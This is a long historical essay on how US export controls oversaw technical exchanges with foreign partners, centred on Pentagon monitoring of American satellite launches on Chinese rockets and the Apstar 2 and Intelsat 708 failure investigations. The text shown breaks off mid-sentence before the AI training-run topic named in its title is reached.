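# Monitoring technical exchanges with foreign partners as an export control: from satellite launches to AI training runs

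## Why export controls came to cover meetings and know-how

Export controls are laws that determine which goods and knowledge may leave a country and who may have them. Officials mostly apply them to goods. An exporter describes a product, a licensing officer checks it against a list, and customs may open the crate. In a few fields, governments also monitor the technical exchanges that come before a shipment. A technical exchange is any meeting, call, document transfer or joint work through which engineers in one country can pass know-how to engineers in another. The United States monitored these exchanges when American satellites were launched on foreign rockets, and the same problem now arises with companies that rent out computing power for training artificial intelligence.

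A satellite locked in a guarded container at a foreign launch site reveals little to the hosts, but an engineer who explains to them why their rocket broke up may teach them a great deal without any hardware moving. American law reflects this difference. According to *Introduction to U.S. Export Controls for the Commercial Space Industry* (2017), a guide for companies new to the business from the Office of Space Commerce and the FAA, launching a satellite is not in itself an export. Helping to work out why a rocket failed is a controlled service, no matter who owns the rocket and even if the helper uses no technical data.

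### What counts as an export

Under US export control law, an export can be much more than a shipment. The term covers sending controlled articles or data abroad, transferring ownership of a satellite to a foreign person, and helping a foreign person with a military item, even if both parties are in the United States. Releasing controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. A conversation in a company's own laboratory can therefore require a licence, though the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or people with certain protected status.

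Such a conversation conveys technical data, which is the information someone needs to design, make, operate, repair or improve a controlled item. The Commerce Department's rules call it "technology". A defense service is help given to a foreign person with an item on the military list. An older text of the State Department's rules, archived by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), defines the term to include help with design, engineering, training, repair and reconstruction, as well as providing any technical data.

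An American company that wants to give a foreign partner this kind of help needs the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement. Officials can attach written conditions, called provisos. A proviso might allow the company to state where the bolts go on the ring that joins the satellite to the rocket, but forbid it to explain how its engineers arrived at that pattern.

Three departments share responsibility for US export controls. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Munitions List, which cover weapons and military services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles items with both civil and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* notes that the BIS control list covers data and know-how as well as equipment. The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security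 Administration (DTSA) reviews licence applications and supplies monitors, the officials who attend meetings or launch work to check that the exporter keeps to the licence. The Pentagon does not issue either kind of licence itself. The split of responsibilities between State and Commerce has changed over the years. Since 2014 most commercial satellites have come under Commerce's lighter rules, but some related services stayed with State. According to the Office of Space Commerce and the FAA, these include help with fitting a satellite to a rocket and with analysing a launch failure.

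### The Bucy report

The State Department has had rules on military exports since 1954. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe these rules as covering the design, repair and overhaul of weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But for goods with civil uses, officials spent most of their effort on products, and by the mid-1970s détente had given them much more trade with the Soviet bloc to review. The Pentagon's research director asked a panel of outside advisers whether this effort was well directed.

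The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments. Its four subcommittees, drawn largely from firms such as Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, each studied one industry: airframes, jet engines, instruments or solid-state devices. All four concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than anything else. Know-how lets a buyer make a product rather than just use it, and then make something better, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back.

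Another reason the task force worried less about products was that its members thought reverse engineering (taking a finished product apart to learn how it was made) rarely reveals current design and manufacturing methods. Manuals and maintenance instructions do contain some know-how, but it is usually as old as the product's design.

The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they work, and found that the more effective methods were those in which the supplier did more. Turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest. Licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures and technical exchanges with continuing contact came next, and all four subcommittees gave each of these the highest rating. Engineering documents and consulting ranked in the middle, with commercial visits lower down. Product sales without operating or maintenance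 data were near the bottom, and trade exhibits came last.

Active methods work well because the receiver can keep asking questions. It asks for a particular piece of information, applies it, runs into something new and asks again, and this continues for some years until it can do the job. It helps if the receiver has a definite goal, competent people and a decent industrial base. The task force thought that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all three.

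The Defense Science Board task force itself called the ranking arbitrary and warned readers not to treat it as a measurement. Still, it is the considered opinion of people who had negotiated such deals, and the close agreement between four rather different industries gives it some support. Manufacturers may have had a commercial interest in recommending easier licences for manufactured goods, but they could also earn money by selling know-how, and the task force complained that some companies were doing so for cash or for access to state-run markets.

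From the ranking came a proposal to redirect scrutiny towards three kinds of export:

- arrays of design and manufacturing information with detailed instructions on how to do things;
- "keystone" equipment, the one special machine or tester that completes a production line;
- products that come with sophisticated operating, application or maintenance know-how.

The task force wanted everything else to move faster, with 90 per cent of licence requests answered within ten days. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 requests a day, of which 20 to 25 concerned Communist countries, and the task force thought officials gave a routine sale as much attention as a contract to teach. It recommended judging products more by what they enable a user to do than by what the buyer promises to do with them. If American firms had made a revolutionary advance, it said, the government should release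 the key elements only to certain allies. The task force also asked for careful monitoring of scientific exchanges between governments, which were then fairly new.

That last request seems inconsistent with the task force's low opinion of monitoring in general. Sellers of large computers to the Soviet bloc already had to keep staff on site and submit a detailed monthly report on how the customer used the machine. The task force expected little from this, because computers are so versatile that nobody could be sure of detecting misuse. The seller also had a conflict of interest, since it had to report violations by its own customer, and its employees had no diplomatic protection if the hosts turned hostile. The objection to monitoring know-how was more fundamental, because an inspector cannot protect know-how that has already been released.

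### What Congress took from it, and what critics said

Three years later the three categories reappeared almost word for word in the U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Act of 1979*. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies based on them, with a first version due by October 1980, and directed that controls should cover both the technologies and the mechanisms that transfer them effectively. It also adopted the distrust of safeguards, telling officials who wrote the rules not to assume that anyone could devise effective ones against diversion to military use. Companies had to report certain agreements with government agencies of restricted countries that cited an official technical cooperation accord and would lead to the export of unpublished technical data. Universities were exempt. Congress repealed most of the Act in August 2018, as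 the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* chapter records, and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act.

The critical technologies list drew doubts before it existed. By January 1979 the Pentagon had named 15 broad areas, among them software, computer networks, telecommunications and sensors. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, found that some people welcomed the exercise because they expected fewer controls and others because they expected more. OTA's analysts also doubted that a list could replace case-by-case review, because an unlisted item might still matter a great deal to a particular buyer and a listed one might be for sale in another country. Whether a given gain is militarily significant is a policy judgement that engineers cannot settle by examining the technology.

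With hindsight the worry about growth looks justified. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War controls and their lessons for policy on China, the turn to know-how widened the American effort. Officials can try to tell a product's civilian customers from its military ones, but the same manufacturing skill serves both. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls over personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Bucy's Defense Science Board task force had instead wanted a drastically shorter list of products, but its own text gave an opening to those who favored wider controls. It held that product sales transfer little know-how, but also that the mere presence of large computers passes on software know-how and trains programmers. If so, some advanced products do transfer know-how, and the line between the two is less firm than the task force's ranking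 suggests.

Cost was the other complaint. A later report, *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, estimated that national-security controls on high-technology trade cost at least $9 billion a year and called much of what the Pentagon was trying to do impractical. The estimate covers all such controls, so it is little help in judging those on know-how in particular. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), regards most American controls since the 1980s as failures that hurt American industry. But he counts designs for military jet engine components among the few successes, and there the controls dealt with know-how as much as with products. He mentions this only in passing and gives no detail, though as a critic of most controls he had no reason to overstate their success.

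### Four ways to control an exchange

A government can control a series of meetings between engineers by forbidding them, as the task force wanted to do for revolutionary advances. A ban is the only option that doesn't depend on how people behave in the meetings. But it also loses the sale and whatever the exporter's own side would have gained from the contact.

A government can license the exchange and trust the exporter to stay within the terms. The comprehensive operations license, a former provision of the U.S. Code, came close to this. Once officials had approved a company's internal system of controls, a single licence let it share technology with its foreign subsidiaries, affiliates and long-term licensees. Such an arrangement takes little work to administer and suits daily contact. Its weakness, which the task force also saw in computer sales, is that exporters would have to report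 their own breaches and suffer the consequences.

Officials can also license the exchange and monitor it. The Pentagon did so at foreign launches of American satellites from 1988, and institutions that host foreign researchers have had to consider milder versions of this approach.

The remaining option is to let the work go ahead and inspect the records afterwards. The Soviet truck factory on the Kama River had a large American computer, and its supplier sent the Commerce Department periodic reports on how the factory divided up the machine's time. The reports came as great piles of printout, and OTA had good reason to believe that officials made spot checks at most, if they read them at all. The factory's equipment was also altered and used to make military vehicles, which a log of computer time would hardly have shown. Records can support a prosecution or a refusal of the next licence,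 but by then the engineers have already learnt what they were taught.

These methods mix in practice, and a monitored exchange normally leaves records too. But monitoring has an advantage over the safeguards that Bucy's task force distrusted in 1976 and Congress distrusted in 1979. Those safeguards applied to things already in the customer's hands, while a monitor at a meeting can act before the know-how is disclosed. This advantage is real only if four conditions hold.

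The monitor has to be present whenever the engineers talk, not only in formal meetings. Active transfer proceeds by question and answer over months or years, and an answer given over dinner or by telephone can convey as much as one given in a meeting. The monitor also needs enough specialist training to understand what the engineers are revealing. An engineer who asks whether the hosts have looked at a certain joint may have told them where the fault lies, but a monitor without the right training will hear only a polite question. The monitor has to know the permitted limit as well. Officials write provisos before the exchange begins, so the limit must be clear enough to apply on the spot to a question nobody foresaw. Finally, the monitor needs the authority to stop the exchange and must be able to do so in the few seconds between a question and its answer.

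If any of these is missing, the government has in effect chosen a different method, even if the licence describes it as monitoring. If the monitor is absent or cannot follow the discussion, officials are trusting the exporter. A monitor who can follow the discussion but cannot interrupt it is only making a record for later inspection. A monitor who does not know what the licence allows will either let everything through or, out of caution, object to permitted conversations.

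## 1988–1998: Pentagon monitors at foreign launches of American satellites

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. The US government and American satellite companies had chosen the shuttle as their main way into orbit, and Titan and Delta rockets also failed later that year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999) says satellite makers then looked abroad, where China was offering launches far below Western prices. At a Senate hearing in May 1998, Senator Fred Thompson put the price of a launch in China at $25 million to $85 million, compared with hundreds of millions elsewhere (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Benefits of Commercial Space Launch for Foreign ICBM and Satellite Programs*, 1999).

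Most officials in the Reagan administration favoured letting China launch American satellites. They expected foreign launches to keep the American satellite industry ahead of its competitors, and they saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, whose rockets remained off limits. Opponents inside the administration feared that launch technology would leak, deliberately or by accident. In September 1988 the administration told Congress that it would license the first exports if China signed agreements on security, liability and prices. In April 1990 a Chinese rocket launched AsiaSat 1, a satellite built by the American manufacturer Hughes. The United States reached similar agreements with Russia in 1993 and Ukraine in 1996.

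China's share of the market for launching American satellites averaged 10 per cent from 1988 to 1998, while French Ariane rockets had about half. But China commonly demanded launch contracts from companies that wanted to sell telecommunications services there, so a manufacturer might need a Chinese launch for reasons other than price.

### Why rocket know-how is missile know-how

William Graham, a former science adviser to Presidents Reagan and Bush, told senators in 1998 that an intercontinental missile is in effect a space rocket whose orbit intersects the Earth at the target. The boosters of China's Long March space rockets also served as its CSS-3 and CSS-4 missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, last updated in 2003, reports a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology in space rockets and long-range missiles. Six were the same, including engines, propellants and staging,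 four were similar, and only the warhead had no counterpart in a space rocket.

This overlap matters more because a satellite maker cannot simply deliver a finished satellite and leave. Graham explained that the people who design the satellite, the fitting that holds it, the nose cone and the rocket have to work closely together and exchange a great deal of detail, because a fault often arises from the way two parts affect each other. A company launching a $200 million satellite also wants the rocket to work. American policy, however, was to release nothing that could improve a foreign country's launch vehicles. *Export Controls* (1999), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), treats this as the purpose of all the safeguards. An American engineer who noticed a flaw in the foreign rocket was therefore supposed to keep quiet, even if the flaw put the employer's satellite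 at risk.

John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told the same hearing that the danger was small. China already had missiles that could reach American cities, and its power to deter rested on their existence. Whether 75 or 90 per cent of them would work made no practical difference to either government, although it mattered a great deal to satellite insurers. The missiles China was developing used solid fuel, so what it learnt in the 1990s about its liquid-fuelled rockets would be of little use for them. The argument about fuel is persuasive for facts about a particular rocket, but less so for methods. Graham thought that perhaps the most critical thing Americans could pass on was skill in interpreting test data and correcting design problems, which engineers can also apply to solid-fuel missiles.

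### The agreements with China

The United States and China signed the first *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards* on 17 December 1988. It covered only Hughes's Asiasat and Aussat satellites, and applied at Hughes's plant in California, during transport and at the launch site. Hughes could release form, fit and function data, the mechanical and electrical facts needed to attach a satellite to a rocket. The agreement listed these as weight, centre of gravity, loads in flight, the adaptor, radio frequencies, the sequence of events and ten other items. Releasing any other controlled data required Washington's prior written approval. China promised not to seek help with designing, operating or repairing the satellite or the rocket.

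Americans trained in security by their government were to control access to the satellite around the clock and escort every foreign visitor. Chinese customs officers could not open the cargo. After a failed launch, China had to return any satellite debris it found without examining or photographing it. The US government could inspect equipment without notice and watch by closed-circuit television, even after the satellite was on the rocket. It could suspend or revoke the export licence if there was clear evidence of a breach. But disputes about what the agreement meant went to diplomats, which did little to help a monitor who was denied access at the site.

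A second agreement, of 11 February 1993, turned the United States' right to monitor into an obligation. In 1988 the United States had kept "the right to oversee and monitor" the exporter's plan for protecting technology. The 1993 text, as quoted by GAO, provides that the US government "shall oversee and monitor" that plan and that China shall permit and facilitate the monitoring. A year later the Commerce Department issued a licence that did not require any monitors.

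### The five licence conditions and the monitor's work

Officials applied the agreements to companies through provisos in their export licences. GAO sorted these conditions into five kinds:

- a limit on the technical data that the exporter may share;
- restrictions on foreigners' physical access to the satellite and its technology;
- compliance with the safeguards agreement between the governments;
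- a technology transfer control plan, which the exporter writes and the Pentagon approves;
- Pentagon monitors at the technical meetings and the launch, at the exporter's expense.

A launch campaign took one to three years, much of it spent in technical interchange meetings, which were held in both countries and lasted several days each. The monitor was there to keep the discussion within the terms of the licence. Work at the launch site took another five to eight weeks. There the monitor also kept a daily log and checked that the company was following its control plan, including the seals on doors and the locks on filing cabinets. A monitor who found a lapse first raised it with the company's staff. If that failed, the monitor telephoned headquarters, where a supervisor could press the company to fix the problem.

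A report from August 1995 describes one such meeting. Motorola's engineers were discussing temperature control with Chinese engineers when the monitor left the room for a minute. A Chinese engineer immediately asked how the satellite's solar panels unfolded in orbit, and a Motorola engineer replied that he didn't think he was allowed to say. The monitor later heard about this and concluded that his presence might do more to discourage the Chinese from asking than to stop the Americans from answering. Monitors sometimes intervened with Americans too. At the launch site for Chinastar 1, they stopped at least two meetings because, GAO reports, officials of an American consulting company were allegedly disclosing more than the safeguards agreement allowed.

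But a monitor could also approve help that the licence was meant to prevent. In 1994 China was having trouble with a kick motor, which had failed in two of five tests. A kick motor is a small solid-fuel rocket that lifts a satellite into a higher orbit and uses technology similar to that in missiles. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, engineers from Martin Marietta offered to help evaluate the motor, and the Pentagon's monitors approved. The engineers pointed out inconsistencies in the Chinese data and recommended better test procedures and insulation. The committee knew of no failures of the motor since then. It considered the help unacceptable, even if it was licensed and monitored, because it went well beyond attaching a satellite to a rocket. GAO reports only that the monitors may have told the company that some of the work was permissible.

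### How many launches had the safeguards

GAO examined how often licences had contained the five conditions. Using files from the State, Commerce and Defense departments and information from manufacturers, its auditors identified more than 100 relevant licences for American communications satellites on Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian rockets from 1989 to February 1999. The licences covered 82 satellites and 43 launch campaigns, of which Russia accounted for 22, China for 20 and Ukraine for one. The auditors did not assess the control plans or the monitors' training, so their count shows what officials required of exporters but little about how well anyone carried out those requirements.

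All 43 campaigns had limits on technical data and physical access, and 35 had all five conditions. Commerce approved the other eight, all before 1997, without requiring monitors, a control plan or explicit compliance with the safeguards agreement.

| Campaign | Launching country | Commerce licence | Monitoring that took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apstar 2 | China | February 1994 | None |
| Faisat 1 | Russia | March 1994 | Air Force staff attended the launch, but not as part of the monitoring programme |
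| Optus B3 | China | May 1994 | Launch and many meetings, at the Pentagon's expense |
| Echostar 1 | China | August 1994 | Launch, at the exporter's expense, and some meetings |
| Echostar 2 | China | August 1994 | Launch cancelled |
| Apstar 1A | China | June 1995 | None |
| Chinasat 7 | China | February 1996 | None |
| Chinastar 1 | China | February 1996 | Launch, at the exporter's expense, but not the earlier meetings |

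In five other campaigns, the Commerce licence had the same omissions, but the exporter also held a State Department licence that made up for them.

The auditors also searched State and Pentagon documents and listed 14 campaigns with possible monitoring problems, unauthorised transfers or other violations. Four of them, Apstar 1A, Chinasat 7, Echostar 1 and Faisat 1, were listed only because official monitors missed some or all of the campaign and the Pentagon could not vouch for what had happened. Boeing's Sea Launch venture, which used Ukrainian rockets, faced 207 charges of exporting technical data without authorisation, but State officials said the violations had not affected national security.

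GAO found that sensitive technology was transferred in at least three campaigns. In two of them, Apstar 2 and Intelsat 708, American companies raised national security concerns by helping to investigate failed launches. In the third, Asiasat 2, the campaign with the kick motor, State officials saw a loss of technology but no significant harm. Of the three, only Apstar 2 was among the eight campaigns with incomplete licences. The licences for Asiasat 2 and Intelsat 708 contained all five conditions, so omissions from Commerce's licences cannot fully explain the transfers.

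### Split licensing and the monitors' bill

The omissions go back to 1992, when the Bush administration split the licensing of commercial satellites between the Commerce and State departments. Commerce took over satellites that had none of nine militarily sensitive technologies, along with the form, fit and function data needed to attach them to a rocket. State kept the more advanced satellites and all technical help beyond the basic data. An exporter with a Commerce licence for a satellite might therefore still need a State licence for technical discussions that went beyond that data. President Clinton moved the remaining commercial satellites to Commerce in 1996, but left the more advanced technical help with State.

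Commerce reasoned that form, fit and function data could go abroad without a licence, so a plan to protect them would serve no purpose. An exporter who discussed nothing else did not need a State licence either. GAO replied that a control plan is meant to stop engineers from going beyond the permitted data, and Commerce's licences contained no mechanism for that. The disagreement also made the monitors' job harder, because two departments gave them different ideas of what engineers could say.

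State and Pentagon officials reviewed the eight applications and did not object to the omissions. They assumed that each exporter would also apply to State, which would then add the missing conditions, but none did. Commerce officials were often unaware of related State licences, and one State Department office issued licences while another commented on Commerce's.

Commerce's licences stated the government's right to monitor but did not require the exporter to pay for it. The Export Administration Act did not allow Commerce to charge for processing an export application, and Commerce regarded the cost of monitors as such a charge. The Pentagon had no staff or budget set aside for monitoring, so it usually did not send monitors when nobody had to reimburse it.

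Under a 1990 proposal, five years of monitoring, at 1.5 launches a year, would have cost $729,800. This was just under $100,000 a launch, or less than 0.5 per cent of the cheapest launch price that Thompson mentioned. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could not establish that anyone ever committed the money. After AsiaSat 1, the Air Force command that had supported the launch said it could not do so again with its existing staff and funds. It recommended a permanent organisation of 8 to 11 people but didn't get one. In 1991 the Pentagon gave the Air Force the job anyway, without extra staff or money.

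The Pentagon noticed the missing conditions in about 1995, and in 1997 Commerce agreed to include all five as standard. Senator Carl Levin argued at the 1998 hearing that the choice of licensing department had made no difference for China, because every satellite needed a presidential waiver and presidents of both parties had granted them. That may be true of approvals, but the choice of department could still determine whether any government monitor attended.

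### What the Cox Committee found

The Cox Committee, a select committee of the House of Representatives, examined how monitoring worked in practice. It had the monitors' logs and questioned monitors, company security managers and David Tarbell, who directed DTSA, the Pentagon office in charge of the programme.

When a company applied for a licence, the Pentagon learnt that it needed to send monitors. But engineers were already speaking by telephone and at marketing meetings before the licence came through, with no monitor present, and the government relied on the company's honour. Tarbell thought a transfer unlikely at this stage, because the parties would be discussing what kind of satellite the customer wanted rather than how to launch it.

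DTSA could not regularly spare its own staff, so it borrowed monitors from Air Force Space Command. The work did not serve Space Command's own mission, and a former Pentagon official said it often sent people who were between jobs or whom it could do without. The monitors received three days' training, mostly on regulations, agreements, licence terms and report-writing. Their understanding of the engineering depended on what they already knew, and some were programme officers rather than engineers. Most of the company security managers the committee interviewed thought the monitors could follow the technical discussions. They may have been right, but companies had little reason to complain about monitors who understood too little.

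An Air Force order of July 1993 called for two to four monitors at the launch site at all times, including a lead monitor who would stay throughout. DTSA usually sent one or two, and as many as five rotated through during one campaign of a few weeks. Each technical meeting built on the one before, but a newly arrived monitor did not know what the previous monitor had allowed or prohibited. After touring a building whose security a predecessor had just approved, one replacement ordered a series of changes.

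Monitors faxed their daily logs to Space Command and DTSA. Space Command stored them and handled only administration. Tarbell did not know whether anyone at DTSA reviewed the logs before they were stored. Only two security matters from monitors reached the director in 13 months. Monitors who called Washington from China sometimes found the entire office away on trips.

The monitors also had little leverage over companies. DTSA could stop a launch, as Tarbell said, but was unlikely to do so over a broken seal or an open filing cabinet. There was no penalty between a complaint and a cancelled launch, and the same lapses kept recurring. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, monitors believed they lacked the authority to enforce the rules. One programme manager at the satellite maker Loral told a monitor that security was ninth on the list of priorities.

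The guards at the site worked for a private firm hired by the satellite maker, and some of them slept on duty. One monitor tested them by breaking into the building that held the satellite, and nobody noticed until he tapped the security supervisor on the shoulder.

### The Freja case

In 1992 China launched Freja, a Swedish Space Corporation satellite, on a Long March 2C. By late September the satellite was on top of the rocket. Over three days the Pentagon's representatives noticed Chinese staff working in the equipment bay directly beneath it, where they could reach its underside. The work was not in the joint procedures, and nobody had told the Americans or the Swedes about it. When the Pentagon monitor tried to watch, the Chinese commander of the launch site stopped him.

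In the meetings that followed, the Chinese said they had been working on their own navigation and guidance equipment, and that this was not a joint operation requiring notice or monitoring. They denied breaking the safeguards agreement, thought the monitor was overzealous, and said they could be trusted not to take technology even when they had access to the satellite. That October, a DTSA official wrote that because nobody had watched the work, the monitors could not state with certainty "that no technology was transferred".

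The Chinese position had some basis. The 1988 agreement, though written for other satellites, also forbade Americans to do anything that would lead to a transfer of Chinese launch technology, and letting a foreign officer look at a rocket's guidance system is a sensitive matter. But the satellite was within reach of the same bay, so protecting one side's secrets meant exposing the other's. The monitor had no way to settle the dispute on the spot.

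A similar problem came up in October 1997 with Loral's Apstar 2R. Chinese workers twice opened the doors in the rocket's nose cone without proper notice. The monitor wanted to be present whenever they opened the doors, but Loral's representative refused to have staff support the monitoring because the launch pad was dangerous. For safety reasons, DTSA accepted a set of rules instead. No more than two Chinese workers could be at an open door, they could not have cameras, and they could reach in only up to the shoulder. A guard was to log each occasion and call the monitor if anyone broke the rules.

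### Transfers that nobody would have seen

The Cox Committee found no witness who could confirm that China had obtained controlled technology through poor security at a launch site. It added that such transfers are hard to prove and that the lack of proof did not mean that none had taken place. Tarbell knew that Chinese staff had sometimes been near satellites without an escort for short periods, but he knew of no resulting transfer that would significantly affect national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also testified in July 1998 that, as far as he knew, no transfer from the three wholly unmonitored launches had contributed to China's missile or military satellite capabilities. Hughes, which had built all three satellites, said that its own security had prevented any transfer.

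The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was much more suspicious. It would have been surprised if China had not used the unmonitored meetings to collect technical information, and it thought the US government was extremely unlikely to find out unless evidence happened to turn up through other channels. The committee inferred this from intelligence agencies' reports on China's wider efforts to acquire American technology, and had not observed a particular leak at those meetings.

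Tarbell and the senators could both be right. He meant transfers that he knew about and that had done military damage, while they meant transfers of technical information in general, most of which nobody would know about. Tarbell and Hughes both had a stake in the matter, since Tarbell ran the monitoring programme and Hughes was under investigation. But Allen Coates, an Air Force officer who had monitored launches until he resigned in November 1998, said that Hughes employees put a successful launch first and were often careless in what they discussed with the Chinese, even with a monitor present.

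The Pentagon did estimate how much someone could learn from access to the satellite itself. Merely seeing or photographing a satellite, the most common kind of violation, would confirm facts that were already public. Two hours of unrestricted access could yield valuable information without leaving a trace, and after 24 hours there would be almost nothing left to learn. The monitors recorded Chinese workers spending an hour or 90 minutes in places where they were not supposed to be, less than the two hours in the estimate. They also recorded a window that may have been open for 21 days.

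Conversations have no such threshold, because a single answer may be enough. They are also less likely to be discovered. Each of the three transfers that GAO counted involved documents: a written failure analysis for Apstar 2, minutes and a draft report for Intelsat 708, and ten copies of the kick-motor study that Martin Marietta had sent to its customer. A spoken answer leaves nothing for an investigator to find unless a monitor writes it down, and DTSA's records were so incomplete that the senators could not work out which meetings its monitors had attended. For Optus B3, the exporter says that monitors attended every technical meeting, but the monitors do not believe they did.

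## 1995–2003: The failure investigations that passed know-how to China

The Air Force's handbook for launch monitors warned that technology is most likely to leak after an accident, because both sides want explanations and ask technical questions. Chinese rockets destroyed American-built satellites in December 1992, January 1995 and February 1996, and each time American engineers helped look for the cause. Monitors attended only the first investigation. The other two, into Apstar 2 and Intelsat 708, led to a criminal inquiry and to civil settlements that the State Department did not conclude until 2003.

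### A rehearsal with monitors present

The rocket lost in December 1992 was a Long March 2E carrying Optus B2, a Hughes satellite. Hughes's engineers came to believe that the fairing, the nose cone that shields a satellite from the air during launch, had collapsed onto the satellite. Because the fairing is part of the rocket, advice on improving it needed a State Department licence, and Hughes did not apply for one. Its staff prepared four slides for the Chinese designers, suggesting that they add a bracket to stop the fairing's two halves from overlapping and strengthen the rivets along the line where the halves separate.

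A June 1993 fax sheet approving the release of the slides has the signature of Allen Coates, a Pentagon monitor. He told the Cox Committee that he did not remember approving them and doubted that he would have. He had no authority to approve them anyway, because a monitor cannot widen a licence.

The Chinese designers would not accept that their rocket was at fault. In May 1993 Hughes and the Chinese launch company signed an agreement in which neither blamed the other. China then added rivets and screws but did not stiffen the structure as Hughes's engineers had recommended. One of those engineers wrote in May 1994 that these were token changes and would not rule out another failure.

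### Apstar 2

On 26 January 1995 another Long March 2E exploded about 50 seconds after lift-off, while carrying Hughes's Apstar 2 satellite. An Air Force major noted the same day that no technology safeguards covered the investigation. Commerce had licensed the launch without requiring monitors, one of the omissions GAO later counted. But the licence forbade Hughes to share detailed design or manufacturing data, and required the company to go to the State Department for anything on the Munitions List.

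Hughes divided its investigators into seven teams. One went to Beijing to work on coupled loads analysis with engineers from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which designs the Long March rockets. This analysis calculates how a rocket and its satellite shake and strain each other in flight. Engineers model each as a mesh of points, join the two models and apply the forces of launch. If either model is too crude, the calculated stresses will be wrong, and a part may break under a load it seemed able to bear. Hughes shared calculations and methods, compared the Chinese results with those for Western rockets and pointed out where the Chinese models were deficient.

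The American engineers also told their Chinese counterparts about errors in the design and in the Chinese investigation:

- The rivets along the fairing's separation line were too weak, and the nose cap, which the Chinese treated as a single dome, was really two pieces with a slit between them.
- The design made too little allowance for buffeting as the rocket approached the speed of sound, especially in winter winds. Both lost rockets had flown in such winds, and the three successful ones had not.
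- The band that clamped the satellite to the rocket had probably slipped, and the fairing may have had too little venting.
- Chinese analysts had misread some of the flight data and missed the rocket's course corrections for wind.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Hughes had done its analysis without the Chinese launch company and written it for insurers. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon described months of close joint work, with meetings in China. Hughes's own account of its Beijing team supports the Pentagon's version.

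Commerce nevertheless approved the release of the findings. On 3 March 1995 Hughes staff and two Commerce officials had agreed that any data that could improve the rocket needed a State Department licence. Eight weeks later Hughes took charts of the fairing's weaknesses to one of those officials, Gene Christiansen, who allowed the company to show them to the Chinese. In August he cleared the full report on a form stating that it contained no design or production data. He consulted neither State nor Defense. He later explained that he had thought the fairing was part of the satellite, and conceded that the approval was a mistake. Hughes's export control coordinator knew that improvements to the rocket needed State's approval, but chose to rely on Christiansen's decision.

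Two people noticed the exchange while it was going on. Mark Rochlin, who was monitoring a Motorola project, heard Chinese officials in Beijing brief other customers on the investigation in such detail that he concluded Hughes had exceeded its licence. He wrote a memorandum on 31 May 1995 and discussed it with DTSA's director, but retired a few days later and never learnt whether anyone acted. In July a CIA analyst visited Hughes's plant, where an engineer described a free exchange in which people had worked together. Commerce did not disclose Hughes's reports to the Pentagon until the summer of 1998, after Congress had begun to ask questions. The Pentagon completed its first assessment that December, almost four years after the explosion. Its analysts had to work from documents and assumed that the engineers had discussed much that nobody wrote down.

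### The Intelsat 708 crash

On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over before it cleared the launch tower. It flew roughly parallel to the ground for 22 seconds and hit a hillside, and the explosion destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral.

This launch had a State Department licence but only one Pentagon monitor. He advised Loral to wait until the area was safe and he had met both sides to agree on how to proceed. Loral's managers ignored him and took over the recovery of the debris. At least two technicians came back with severe headaches and bulging eyes and needed oxygen. The monitor could not stop Loral's programme manager from going to the crash site unaccompanied.

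By then, Chinese officials had kept the Americans away from the wreckage for about 12 hours. The explanations given were that the officials were making the site safe, removing bodies, or searching for the satellite's encryption devices, which protect it from unauthorised commands. The monitor believed that the Americans had recovered these devices, but Loral's engineers in California examined the debris and found that the Americans had not.

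### The review committee

Insurers, who had already paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures, would not cover the next launch until independent experts had reviewed China's investigation. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sells Chinese launches, asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and a German company, along with retired experts from other firms.

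Loral's licences did not cover a failure investigation. Two licences it had received that winter for other launches expressly prohibited sharing data for such an investigation. On 11 April Loral's president told the company's security committee about Lim's new role. Stephen Bryen, an outside member, advised sending any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it. The others agreed, but nobody took on the task or told Lim.

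The review began in Palo Alto on 22 April without a briefing on export rules. When someone raised the point, Lim left the room, and about ten minutes later Loral's technology control manager, William Schweickert, arrived. He told the members that they had no licence but could receive Chinese data, ask questions, and accept or reject the conclusions. He knew that comparable licences required Pentagon monitors at any discussion with the Chinese and that none would attend, but he thought there was too little time to apply for a licence. By not applying, Loral also avoided being monitored. Congress later made monitors compulsory at failure investigations.

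The committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and then in Beijing. One evening the members discussed possible causes among themselves in a Beijing hotel. A witness told the Cox Committee that China had almost certainly recorded them, and one participant in the discussion admitted they had probably said things there that they would not have said in front of the Chinese.

The investigations focused on the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses the rocket's orientation. Its sensors sit on a platform inside pivoting frames, each turned by a motor. Chinese engineers blamed a broken wire to the inner frame's motor. Because the rocket had veered three times, they supposed that the wire had repeatedly lost and regained contact. But their simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. A sensor on the follow-up frame had given a flat reading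 throughout, which they dismissed as bad data.

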